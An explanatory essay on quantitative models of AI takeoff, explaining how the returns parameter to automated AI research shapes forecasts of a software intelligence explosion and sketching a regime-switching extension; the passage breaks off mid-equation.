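# Takeoff models when returns to AI research switch between paradigms

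## What is the returns parameter, and why do takeoff forecasts depend on it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress speeds up as a result. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Forecasters now treat it as a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces still better AI. Takeoff usually means the period in which this loop would carry AI from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. Quantitative takeoff models estimate how long that period would last and how much progress would occur during it.

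Many recent models cover only software. One reason, given by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is that a company can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. The modellers therefore hold the stock of computing hardware ("compute") fixed, assume that AI has taken over all AI research, and ask whether progress would still accelerate. A large acceleration under those conditions would be a software intelligence explosion.

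The feedback loop alone does not determine whether progress accelerates, because research also gets harder as it goes on. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. The available hardware can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and progress accelerates. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which means it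 must less than double each time.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The definition uses cumulative effort because today's technology builds on all earlier work. As Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, hiring twice as many researchers overnight does not double the level of technology the next morning.

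"Software" here means everything that improves AI other than more computing hardware, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the tools and prompts around a model. None of this comes in natural units, so modellers convert it into copies. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many AI copies in parallel. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this conversion makes enough weak researchers equivalent to any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's most accomplished people, which he finds implausible. The objection doesn't change the algebra below, but it does mean that S is less well defined than it looks in the equations.

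### The law of motion

A law of motion is an equation for how fast something changes given where it stands now. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has this one for software:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how much researchers add to it per unit of time. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L with experimental compute C. The constants a, b and c only set the scale and drop out of everything that follows. The results depend on three exponents.

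λ stands for stepping on toes. People who work on a problem at the same time duplicate one another and get in one another's way, so doubling research input does not double the pace. With Forethought's central value of 0.6, it raises the pace by a factor of about 1.5.

β stands for fishing-out, the tendency of improvements to become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Dividing the first equation by S gives the percentage growth rate, a · R^λ · S^(−β). With research input held fixed, each doubling of software therefore cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. At β = 0.25 that is a loss of about 16 percent per doubling.

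α is the weight of cognitive labour, as against compute, in research input. At α = 0.5, twice the labour with the same compute gives about 1.4 times the research input. This way of mixing two inputs, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, carries an assumption that matters a good deal. Extra labour always helps somewhat, however little compute there is per researcher. Anyone who expects experiments to be a hard bottleneck has most reason to quarrel with this line of the model, and Forethought itself flags the assumption as important.

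The product of λ and α is the parallel-labour exponent, p. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the research workforce doubles all at once. Forethought's central values give p = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces this law to a 1995 model of productivity in a whole economy by the economist Charles Jones, which later researchers applied to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. The paper considers the law appropriate wherever exponentially growing inputs should eventually produce exponentially growing output. This criterion assumes that one λ and one β describe the field throughout.

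### Where r = 1 comes from

Suppose first that humans still do the research, that their number grows at a steady rate, and that compute is fixed. The growth rate of software is proportional to L^(λα) · S^(−β). It holds steady only if the push from more labour exactly cancels the drag from fishing-out:

λα × (growth rate of labour) = β × (growth rate of software)

Rearranging gives the ratio of software growth to labour growth, and that ratio is r:

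r = λα/β = p/β

Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as the workforce in this steady state, so the ratio is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative effort.

Next, hand the research over to AI. Cognitive labour is now proportional to software, since twice the software amounts to twice the copies. Putting S in place of L makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). The exponent there is the acceleration exponent, φ, which says how many times the pace of progress doubles for each doubling of software:

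φ = λα − β = p(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, φ is positive and each doubling of software speeds up progress. If r is below 1, progress slows. At r = 1, each doubling of software provides exactly the extra labour needed for the next doubling.

Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before it, or 2^(−φ) for short. Most of the later arithmetic uses this rule.

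So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p determines how strongly. It is easy to overlook p when comparing forecasts. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the example leaves out stepping on toes, which amounts to setting p to 1. With p = 0.3, the same r lengthens each doubling by only 9 percent. A lower r can even come with a higher φ. Chan and colleagues' illustration has a labour exponent of 1.40 and β of 1.01, so r is only about 1.4, but φ is 0.39, more than double its value when r = 2.5 and p = 0.3.

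### Three worked cases

The table applies the rule with p = 0.3 and a first doubling that takes one month. The one-month length is arbitrary, and the figures are illustrations of the equation, not forecasts. Ten doublings multiply software by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

| r | φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
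| 2.5 | 0.18 | 12% shorter | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 0 | the same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 months | 101 months |

In the case Forethought works through, r = 2.5 and the pace of progress doubles about every five and a half doublings of software. The pace increases only gradually from one doubling to the next, but the gains compound, so the second ten doublings take under two months. At r = 1, growth is exponential. At r = 0.6, the pace halves every five doublings. Even then, software improves a thousandfold in under two years in this example because the starting pace is high, and the slowdown has a large effect only after that.

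The effect of r is also asymmetric, because φ has an upper limit but no lower limit. However large r becomes, φ can never exceed p, so with p = 0.3 the pace can double at most once every 3.3 doublings of software. With the same p and r = 0.1, φ is −2.7 and each doubling of software takes about six and a half times as long as the last.

### Infinite software in finite time

With r = 2.5 held constant, the doublings take 1 month, 0.88 months, 0.78 months and so on. These numbers shrink by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

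total time = (first doubling time) / (1 − 2^(−φ))

In this example, software reaches infinity in the equation after about 8.5 months. The same happens for any constant r above 1, though at r = 1.2 it takes about 29 months from the same start. In Eth and Davidson's toy explosion, the first doubling takes 2 months and each later doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before, so software reaches infinity after 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

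Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects the blow-up to happen, and suggests treating its date as physicists treat infinities in their models, as a sign that some neglected effect must take over before then. Chan and colleagues name two candidates for this effect, the need to solve some problems in sequence and the limit on hardware speed. Davidson and colleagues argue more generally that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, because returns worsen near a physical limit and r drops below 1. Their historical example of acceleration is the human population, whose doubling time fell from about 1,100 years at the start of the common era to 40 years between 1960 and 2000. The population has not doubled again since then, and its growth has slowed.

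Ord adds an argument against the blow-up that does not depend on limits on software. In a continuous equation, every improvement feeds back into research instantly, but real improvements have to go through design, experiments and often a training run. He calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. If it has any minimum above zero, only finitely many trips fit into a finite period and each adds a finite amount, so software cannot reach infinity by any date. Growth could still be faster than any exponential while the generation time was falling. The blow-up date is therefore a poor forecasting target, though the equation may describe many of the doublings before it quite well. How many depends on how long r stays above 1, which cannot be worked out from an equation with a constant r. Forethought therefore adds a ceiling, beyond which software in the model cannot improve,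 and lets r decline as software approaches it.

### One letter, several quantities

Papers in this literature use the letter r for different quantities, and nearly all of them put the critical value at 1, so a mix-up can go unnoticed. Ord's r is the exponent on capability in dA/dt = kA^r, which is 1 + φ in the notation above. With p = 0.3, Forethought's r = 2.5 becomes 1.18 on Ord's scale, and r = 0.6 becomes 0.8. Both measures are above 1 exactly when progress accelerates, though their values differ.

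Chan and colleagues write r = λ/β, as do Erdil and colleagues. Chan and colleagues leave compute out, so their λ is the exponent on labour and corresponds to p. Putting Forethought's λ of 0.6 and β of 0.25 into that formula would mistakenly give r = 2.4, whereas Forethought's own definition gives 1.2. Tadepalli uses two r's. One measures returns in efficiency, meaning research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and the other measures returns in capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion in his model, because the lower one eventually determines the rate of progress.

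Below, r always means λα/β, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort with compute held fixed. Ord's quantity is always written as 1 + φ.

### Paradigms, regimes and the constant r

The derivation of r treats λ, α and β as fixed, but researchers sometimes switch to new methods. A paradigm is a family of methods that researchers improve cumulatively. In a model, a paradigm is represented by a regime, which is a stretch of the model's path during which one returns schedule and one ceiling apply. The arrival rate is the chance that a new regime begins per unit of time, research effort or software progress.

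Computer chess provides a small example. Erdil and colleagues chart the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024, and find a visible jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. That jump was in the level of software. A new paradigm could also change the returns, so that the next doubling takes more or less research effort than it would have with the old methods, which would alter the whole path of later progress.

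Forethought acknowledges that its model follows smooth trends and doesn't allow for a radical new paradigm, or for the current one ceasing to yield progress soon after AI takes over the research. Forethought concludes that the model understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

Averaging r over the different regimes does not solve this problem. Suppose software makes half its doublings at r = 2.5 and half at r = 0.6, with p at 0.3 throughout. The average r is 1.55, and a constant r of 1.55 would produce steady acceleration. But φ depends on 1/r, and its two values, 0.18 and −0.2, nearly cancel, so progress ends up slightly slower than it began. This leaves the question of how to forecast takeoff when nobody knows in advance when r will change or to what.

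## How do existing takeoff models let returns change?

Every takeoff model needs an assumption about how r changes as software improves. Some modellers hold r constant, while Forethought lets it fall steadily to zero. The larger models add hardware, spending and partial automation but treat returns in much the same ways.

### Constant returns

Chan and colleagues assume constant returns. They calculate that if r stays where historical estimates put it and no other bottleneck appears, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

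The calculation, which they set out in their supplementary materials, takes only a few lines. Their law of motion is the one in the previous section with compute left out:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is effective research labour, so φ equals λ − β under full automation. They average the estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research, which gives the λ of 1.40, β of 1.01 and φ of 0.39 mentioned earlier. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Software has to double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39) for the growth rate to rise tenfold.

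For the length of the first doubling they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how often software improvements halve the compute needed to train a system to a given level. They round 8.5 doublings up to 9 and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

This calculation starts from today's pace and assumes no jump in speed on the first day of automation, so the whole tenfold rise has to come from acceleration. That assumption is conservative, but the one about labour is much less so. With λ at 1.40, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by about 2.6, whereas Forethought caps the parallel-labour exponent p at 0.6. If r stays at about 1.39 and p is set to 0.3, φ falls to 0.08. The tenfold rise then takes about 40 doublings and six years, during which software improves roughly a trillionfold. The forecast of a year and a half therefore depends at least as much on the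 labour exponent as on r.

The constant r also can't last much beyond the point where the calculation stops. If the same series continued, software would reach an infinite level after about 19 months, less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their constant r is best read as a claim about nine doublings, over which software improves about 500-fold.

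### Returns that fall towards a ceiling

Forethought builds the limit into its simulation as a ceiling on software, where r reaches zero. On the way there, each doubling of software takes the same fixed amount off r. If r₀ is the starting value and the ceiling is D doublings away, then after n doublings

r = r₀ · (1 − n/D)

The simulation moves forward one doubling at a time. It uses the current r and the rule in the previous section to calculate how long the next doubling takes, then lowers r by r₀/D.

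Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1. Setting r to 1 in the equation above and rearranging gives

n/D = 1 − 1/r₀

At Forethought's median r₀ of 1.2, the pace of progress peaks one sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. If the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, the peak comes after a little under two of them, when software is about 70 times better than at the start. Progress then slows over the remaining orders of magnitude, of which there are more than nine.

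Forethought runs the simulation many times, each time drawing four parameters at random from the ranges below. It draws the distance to the ceiling uniformly and the other three parameters log-uniformly, meaning every doubling within a parameter's range is equally likely.

| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
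| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Forethought defines that moment as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers expected this to speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts to 10 for software alone. Its own equations give 15. Forethought chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

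The ceiling is the least certain number in the table. Forethought starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning uses about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and supposes that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10^28. Such a system would learn about four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, or two to six after allowing for uncertainty. AI could also learn more efficiently than people do, because people see very little data for the size of their brains, spend most of their time on things unrelated to their profession, and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints. Multiplying rough guesses for these and similar factors gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 to avoid possible double counting. The total room for improvement is then 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Since the effective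 compute behind AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, Forethought treats each order of magnitude as one year of progress. It concedes that these gains would far exceed any on record. The largest documented improvement it cites is a hundredfold gain, over three years, in the efficiency of training a system equal to GPT-2, an early language model.

### What the simulation finds

In 57 percent of runs, software improvements alone compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and in 18 percent they compress at least ten. They compress the same amounts into four months in 41 and 12 percent of runs. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to growing compute, so software alone must make six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress.

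A simple comparison suggests that these numbers come from the initial speed-up rather than the feedback loop. If the pace stayed at its starting level in every run until software hit the ceiling, fitting three years of progress into one would need an initial speed-up of at least 6, and 60 percent of Forethought's draws are above that. The table compares Forethought's results with this constant-pace case for all four outcomes. The right-hand column is an illustration calculated from the sampled ranges and does not come from Forethought.

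| Outcome | Forethought's simulation | Pace stays at its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 or more years in one year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 or more years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 or more years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The main figure of 57 percent would hardly change if r were always 1, because the runs that accelerate roughly cancel out the runs that slow down. Returns matter much more for extreme outcomes. For example, ten years of progress in four months never happens without acceleration.

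The path at the median settings looks similar. Eleven years of overall progress corresponds to 22 years of software progress. Forethought assumes that software, measured in equivalent AI copies, has recently doubled every three months, so 22 years is 88 doublings. With an initial speed-up of 8, r₀ of 1.2 and p of 0.3, the pace rises by about a third over the first fifteen doublings and returns to its starting level after about 28, just under nine months in. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if the pace had stayed at its starting level.

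A higher starting r greatly changes the outcome, because progress accelerates faster and for longer. These figures illustrate the equations and again use 88 doublings and p = 0.3.

| Starting r | Share of the distance covered before r reaches 1 | Peak pace, compared with the starting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | the same |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times |
| 1.7 | 41% | 6 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | almost 60 times |
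| 3.6 | 72% | almost 900 times |

When r is 3.6, progress peaks at an enormous speed but only briefly, because software has little room left to improve. No run can contain more than 16 years of progress, however high r is, because the ceiling is at most that far away. Forethought concludes that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster than today's without a major paradigm shift, and this conclusion follows almost directly from where it set the ceiling.

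### How much depends on the shape of the decline

Forethought also applies the same straight-line decline in r to the years before AI takes over the research. Its estimate of r from past research is about 1.7, but that describes today's software. It expects software to improve by about three orders of magnitude by 2030, each lowering r by 0.17, which brings r down to 1.2. Without this adjustment, progress would accelerate for 41 percent of the distance instead of 17.

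One variant of the simulation drops the adjustment and models the years before full automation directly. It starts with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling 9 to 19 years away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, while the chance of three or more years of progress in one year barely changes. Another variant requires training runs to become shorter as progress speeds up, which partly addresses Ord's point about generation time. This hardly changes the results.

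Nobody has observed returns declining in a straight line, and Forethought writes that this assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen early if many of the remaining improvements need huge experiments that nobody can afford to run, or they might stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In the second case, with r₀ at 1.2 and a ceiling 88 doublings away, r would stay at 1.2 for about 80 doublings and the pace would rise 16-fold. With a straight-line decline from the same starting point to the same ceiling, the pace would rise by a third. Even a precise estimate of today's r can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

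The same choice affects Chan and colleagues' forecast. Eleven orders of magnitude is about 37 doublings of training efficiency, the unit they use. If r starts at their 1.39 and falls linearly to zero over that distance, with their labour exponent unchanged, it reaches 1 after about ten doublings and 20 months. By then the pace has risen about fivefold, and afterwards it falls. The tenfold rise happens only if the ceiling is about 16 orders of magnitude away, at the top of Forethought's range.

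Both schedules are also smooth, and Forethought acknowledges that smooth trends understate the chance of extreme outcomes. For this reason, the 18 percent estimate for ten years of progress in one year is probably too low, and so is the estimated chance of very little progress.

### Models that also cover hardware and partial automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, the Full Takeoff Model, covers the whole economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, which are for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Labour, capital and AI contribute to each, and AI does a growing share of the tasks. Takeoff in this model is the period between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and its median length is 3.6 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*,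 Davidson describes capabilities as increasing continuously with more training compute and better algorithms, an account that does not include sudden changes of method.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, links AI development to investment and economic output. Users can adjust settings including the returns to research investment and the limits on hardware efficiency. Both *GATE* and Davidson's model use semi-endogenous growth equations, the same family as the law of motion in the previous section, to model how research improves software. A user who doubts the default returns can change them and rerun the model, but the model doesn't update that number partway through a run to reflect researchers finding a better method.

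The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the current model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides the future into three stages: AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in research taste, and finally improves itself without human help. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Progress accelerates through taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This is the same comparison that r measures, except that the gains come from better choices of experiment rather than from extra copies.

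In the equation for software, β is a fixed number within each run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also treats β as a single parameter in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which simplifies the AI Futures model. METR draws the parameters from probability distributions and finds that a high β and slow automation delay the date of near-complete automation more than anything else. In the AI Futures model, improvements in taste taper off as AI approaches what the AI Futures Project calls the limits of intelligence. The project's simulations range from takeoffs lasting months to explosions that fizzle out and need more compute before AI becomes superintelligent.

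The AI Futures Project accounts for a change in returns only by adjusting its model's results by judgement after the simulation has run. The model gives a 26 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and Eli Lifland, one of its developers, raises this to 30 percent. One of his two main reasons is that AI projects with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that depend less on experiments. In the notation of the previous section, this would raise α, the weight of labour in research, and therefore both p and r. Such a shift is a plausible example of a new regime. Adjusting the result by judgement may be reasonable for a forecast, but it does not show when the shift would happen or what path progress would take before and after it.

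Tadepalli takes constant returns furthest. The quantities behind his separate returns for capability and efficiency both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

share of research tasks only humans can do = A^(−μ)

research output per unit of compute on the other tasks = c · A^η

The exponents μ and η are constant at every level of technology, which he flags as an important assumption. From recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, which happens in 49 percent of his simulated draws. He declines to treat that figure as the probability of an explosion.

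His definition of an explosion also depends on constant returns. It requires the growth rate to keep rising with technology however far technology advances, so a temporary acceleration doesn't count. A model with a ceiling can never meet this condition, because r always ends up below 1. Forethought's simulation therefore contains no explosions by his definition, even in the runs where ten years of progress take four months. The 49 percent and 18 percent figures measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other.

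### No surprises within a run

The table sets the six models side by side.

| Model | What happens to returns as software improves | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | r stays constant | nothing, since it is a single calculation |
| Forethought | r falls by an equal step per doubling and is zero at the ceiling | initial speed-up, starting r, p, distance to the ceiling |
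| AI Futures Project | ideas get harder to find at a fixed rate, and gains in taste taper off near the limits of intelligence | the model's parameters |
| *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | semi-endogenous growth, with no change of method | the model's parameters |
| *GATE* | semi-endogenous growth, with returns that the user sets | the user's settings |
| Tadepalli | both exponents stay constant at every level of technology | six inputs estimated from data |

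None of these models includes a random change of regime. A constant schedule keeps r fixed, and a declining one lowers it only as software improves, so r never rises under either. Once r falls below 1 in Forethought's simulation, progress keeps slowing until software reaches the ceiling.

In models with partial automation, the feedback from AI to research can strengthen for a while because AI takes over more of the work. But this happens gradually and follows from the level of technology, and the returns to a given amount of research don't improve.

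Drawing the parameters at random does not let returns change abruptly within a run. When Forethought draws a starting r of 0.6 for one run and 2.4 for another, each run follows its own smooth schedule to the end. The spread of results reflects uncertainty about which smooth path AI is already on. No run includes a year-long slowdown that ends because researchers find a better method, or a drop in r from 2.4 to 0.6 within a few weeks because the old method is exhausted.

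## How would a model with switching returns be built?

To let returns switch at random, a modeller has to add two rules to a simulation like Forethought's, one for when a new regime begins and one for what it changes. The second rule has to specify more than a new value of r, because the pace of progress after a switch also depends on how much of the earlier fishing-out of ideas carries over.

### The path within a regime

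The factor in the doubling-time rule, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), combines two effects. The extra AI copies speed up the next doubling by a factor of 2^p, and fishing-out slows it down by a factor of 2^(p/r). A model with one regime can use the combined factor, but a model with switches has to track the two effects separately, because the extra copies keep working after a change of method, while the fishing-out may not carry over.

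Let n be the number of software doublings since the run began, and let F be the accumulated fishing-out, counted in halvings of the pace. The pace in doublings per month is then

v = v₀ · 2^(p·n − F)

where v₀ is the pace at the start. Each doubling of software adds 1 to n and p/r to F. If F has reached 5, a workforce of a given size makes progress 32 times more slowly than it would have at the start. With a single regime, this equation gives exactly the same path as the doubling-time rule.

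For the schedule of r within a regime, the simplest choice is Forethought's straight line. If the regime began m doublings ago with its ceiling D doublings away,

r = r₀ · (1 − m/D)

A modeller could use other schedules inside each regime and still apply the switching rules below. One option is Ord's general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where A is AI capability and f can be any positive function. The time needed to go from one level of capability to another is the integral of 1/f(A) between them. Ord shows that the form of f matters as well as its steepness. If f(A) is A·log(A), capability eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas it does if f(A) is A raised to any power above 1.

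Describing a path like this also requires a definition of acceleration that applies at one moment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines progress as accelerating if a 1 percent rise in the level of technology raises the amount of new technology per unit of time by more than 1 percent, with outside inputs held fixed. In the notation used here, the percentage rise in new technology per unit of time is 1 + φ. The paper doesn't require φ to stay constant, and it points out that acceleration at one time does not imply acceleration forever. By this definition, a run can contain several separate accelerations, none of which Tadepalli's definition would count as an explosion.

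### Why the switch has to be random

A modeller could simply write a change of r into the run after thirty doublings, say. The economist James Hamilton discusses the same shortcut in statistics. An analyst who sees a break in a data series can fit one equation before the break and another after it. But Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, objects that this fix is not a believable account of what produced the data, since nobody at the start could have predicted the break with certainty. A complete model also needs probabilities for the break itself. His simplest version has two equations:

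y_t = c(s_t) + ρ · y_(t−1) + ε_t

Pr(s_t = j, given s_(t−1) = i) = π_ij

Here y is the series, such as a country's growth rate, ρ is the part of last period's value that carries over, and ε is random noise. The regime s is 1 or 2 and determines the constant c. The second equation makes s a Markov chain, so the chance of moving to another regime depends only on the current one. Setting π₂₂ to 1 makes a move to the second regime permanent.

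In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) applied this method to American output after the Second World War. The economy in his model switches between a positive and a negative average growth rate, and the analyst has to infer the current regime from the data. Hamilton estimated that a typical recession leaves output permanently about 3 percent lower, even though growth returns to normal. Similarly, in a takeoff model, a regime of fast progress that lasts only a few months still leaves software permanently better.

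Two regimes are enough for Hamilton's purpose because recessions and recoveries recur. But a new AI paradigm is unlikely to have the same returns as an earlier one, so the takeoff model draws new parameters at every switch.

For the mathematics of smooth motion with random interruptions, the natural source is Davis (1984), in *Optimization of piecewise-deterministic Markov models*. Processes of this kind follow an ordinary equation of motion most of the time and occasionally jump. Three ingredients define one:

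between jumps: dx/dt = f(x)

chance of no jump before time t: exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x(u)) du)

at a jump: the new x comes from a probability distribution that may depend on the old x

The state x has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. The level of software alone isn't enough, because two runs can reach the same level after very different amounts of fishing-out. Here the state consists of n, F, m, r₀ and D. The function h is the chance of a jump per unit of time. It can depend on the state, so jumps can become more frequent as research speeds up.

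Davis's processes can also jump with certainty when they hit a boundary. A modeller could treat the ceiling as such a boundary and start a new regime whenever software reaches it. That would assume researchers find a new paradigm the moment they exhaust the old one, which seems unlikely. In the version below, software stays at the ceiling until a new paradigm arrives at a random time.

### Four things a switch can change

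A new regime can change any combination of the software level, the ceiling, the accumulated fishing-out and r. In the table, J is the size of a jump in software, measured in doublings, and k is the share of the old fishing-out that carries over to the new regime.

| What changes | Pace at the moment of the switch | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Level of software, up by J doublings | rises by a factor of 2^(pJ) | continues from a higher level |
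| r | stays the same | accelerates or slows according to the new r |
| Ceiling | stays the same | r falls sooner or later than before |
| Fishing-out, from F to kF | rises by a factor of 2^((1−k)F) | continues at the higher pace, with r unchanged |

A jump in level represents a method that is already better when researchers adopt it, such as the neural networks that Stockfish's developers introduced in 2020. With p at 0.3, an eightfold improvement (J = 3) makes research about 1.9 times as fast. People disagree sharply about how large such a jump might be in AI. *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that getting a paradigm that doesn't rely on imitation learning to be relevant at all would be only slightly easier than getting it to superintelligence. On that view, J could be enormous. One person replied that researchers could mix the new paradigm with large language models,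 making the takeoff smoother and slower. A modeller who accepts this reply would use a small J and let the remaining gains come through r over many doublings.

The ceiling and r can also change separately. A new paradigm might offer no faster progress at first but leave far more room for improvement. In that case, r starts at its previous value and declines more slowly.

Some switches should make returns worse. A downward switch might represent a ceiling that turns out to be nearer than expected, or a newly adopted method whose early results were misleading. Discovering a poor method wouldn't normally lower returns, because researchers could keep using the old one. The modeller needs to decide how common downward switches are. If researchers can always recognise and refuse a worse regime, every switch improves returns, and the model is biased towards fast takeoffs before any data is considered.

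The distribution for the new r is hard to choose. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 describes uncertainty about a single value, r at the moment when AI takes over research, and not how much r varies between paradigms. Every paradigm might have an r near 1.2 that nobody can measure precisely, or r might vary over a wider range than Forethought's. Forethought's range can therefore serve only as a placeholder in an illustration.

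### Why a new r is not enough

Suppose software has doubled twenty times at a constant r of 1.2, with p at 0.3, and a new paradigm then raises r to 3. In the original law of motion, the switch lowers β = p/r from 0.25 to 0.1. If S started at 1, it is now 2^20, so the fishing-out term S^(−β) rises from 2^(−5) to 2^(−2), and progress immediately becomes eight times faster.

That jump comes from the choice of units. If the modeller had started counting S ten doublings earlier, the same change in β would have raised the pace about 23-fold. The doubling-time rule avoids this problem by carrying the last doubling time forward, so the pace doesn't jump. But this is also a strong assumption, because it means the new paradigm inherits all the fishing-out of the old one. If it inherited none, the pace would rise 32-fold at the switch. In each of these calculations, r goes from 1.2 to 3.

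So the modeller has to choose k explicitly, from 0, where the new regime inherits nothing, to 1, where it inherits everything. The choice matters most when a new regime arrives during a stall, because with full inheritance it starts at the stalled pace however high its r is.

Neither extreme is very plausible. Chan and colleagues define software advances broadly, including better research management, synthetic data and training environments. Many of these would survive a change of paradigm, so researchers could not make the same easy improvements again. Other improvements, such as small adjustments to one kind of network, may have no counterpart in the new paradigm, which would have easy improvements of its own.

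The economics of invention offers another reason to expect partial inheritance. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* describes a search model that Evenson and Kislev introduced in 1976. In this model, an idea counts as an improvement only if it beats the best existing one, so improvements become harder to find as the best idea gets better. A new paradigm would give researchers a fresh set of ideas to search, but these would still have to beat the best results of the old paradigm.

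F counts only the fishing-out since the run began, so setting k = 0 restores the conditions at that date, when the old paradigm had already lost its easiest improvements. To represent a completely unexplored paradigm, the modeller has to let F fall below zero. The parallel-labour exponent p has the same units problem as β. If a new paradigm depends less on experiments and so raises p, putting the new p into 2^(p·n) would apply it to all the earlier doublings too. A modeller who wants p to change would need to add up its effect doubling by doubling, as F does for fishing-out. The version here keeps p fixed.

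### Three clocks for new arrivals

The remaining choice is what makes new regimes arrive. The arrival rate q can be set per month, per unit of research effort, or per doubling of software, and each option gives a different chance of a switch in the coming month.

| Clock | Chance per month | Where paradigms come from |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | q | sources that AI research does not speed up |
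| Cumulative research effort | q · 2^(p·n) | deliberate search by the research workforce |
| Doublings of software | q · v | progress within the current paradigm |

(For large values these are rates rather than probabilities. The chance of at least one arrival is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the rate added up over the period.)

If paradigms switch on a calendar clock, a thousand times more AI researchers would not bring the next one any sooner. This might be right if new paradigms depend on a new generation of chips, slow progress in neuroscience, or individual scientists outside the automated research effort. Hamilton's constant transition probabilities also work this way, since the chance of a switch is the same in every period.

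The effort clock treats a paradigm as something researchers find by looking for it. Chan and colleagues count novel paradigms among the software advances that AI research could produce, which fits this clock better than the calendar. The best-known economic precedent is *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992). In its simplest form, innovations arrive at random at a rate proportional to the number of researchers N, and each one multiplies productivity A by the same factor γ:

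arrival rate = θ · N

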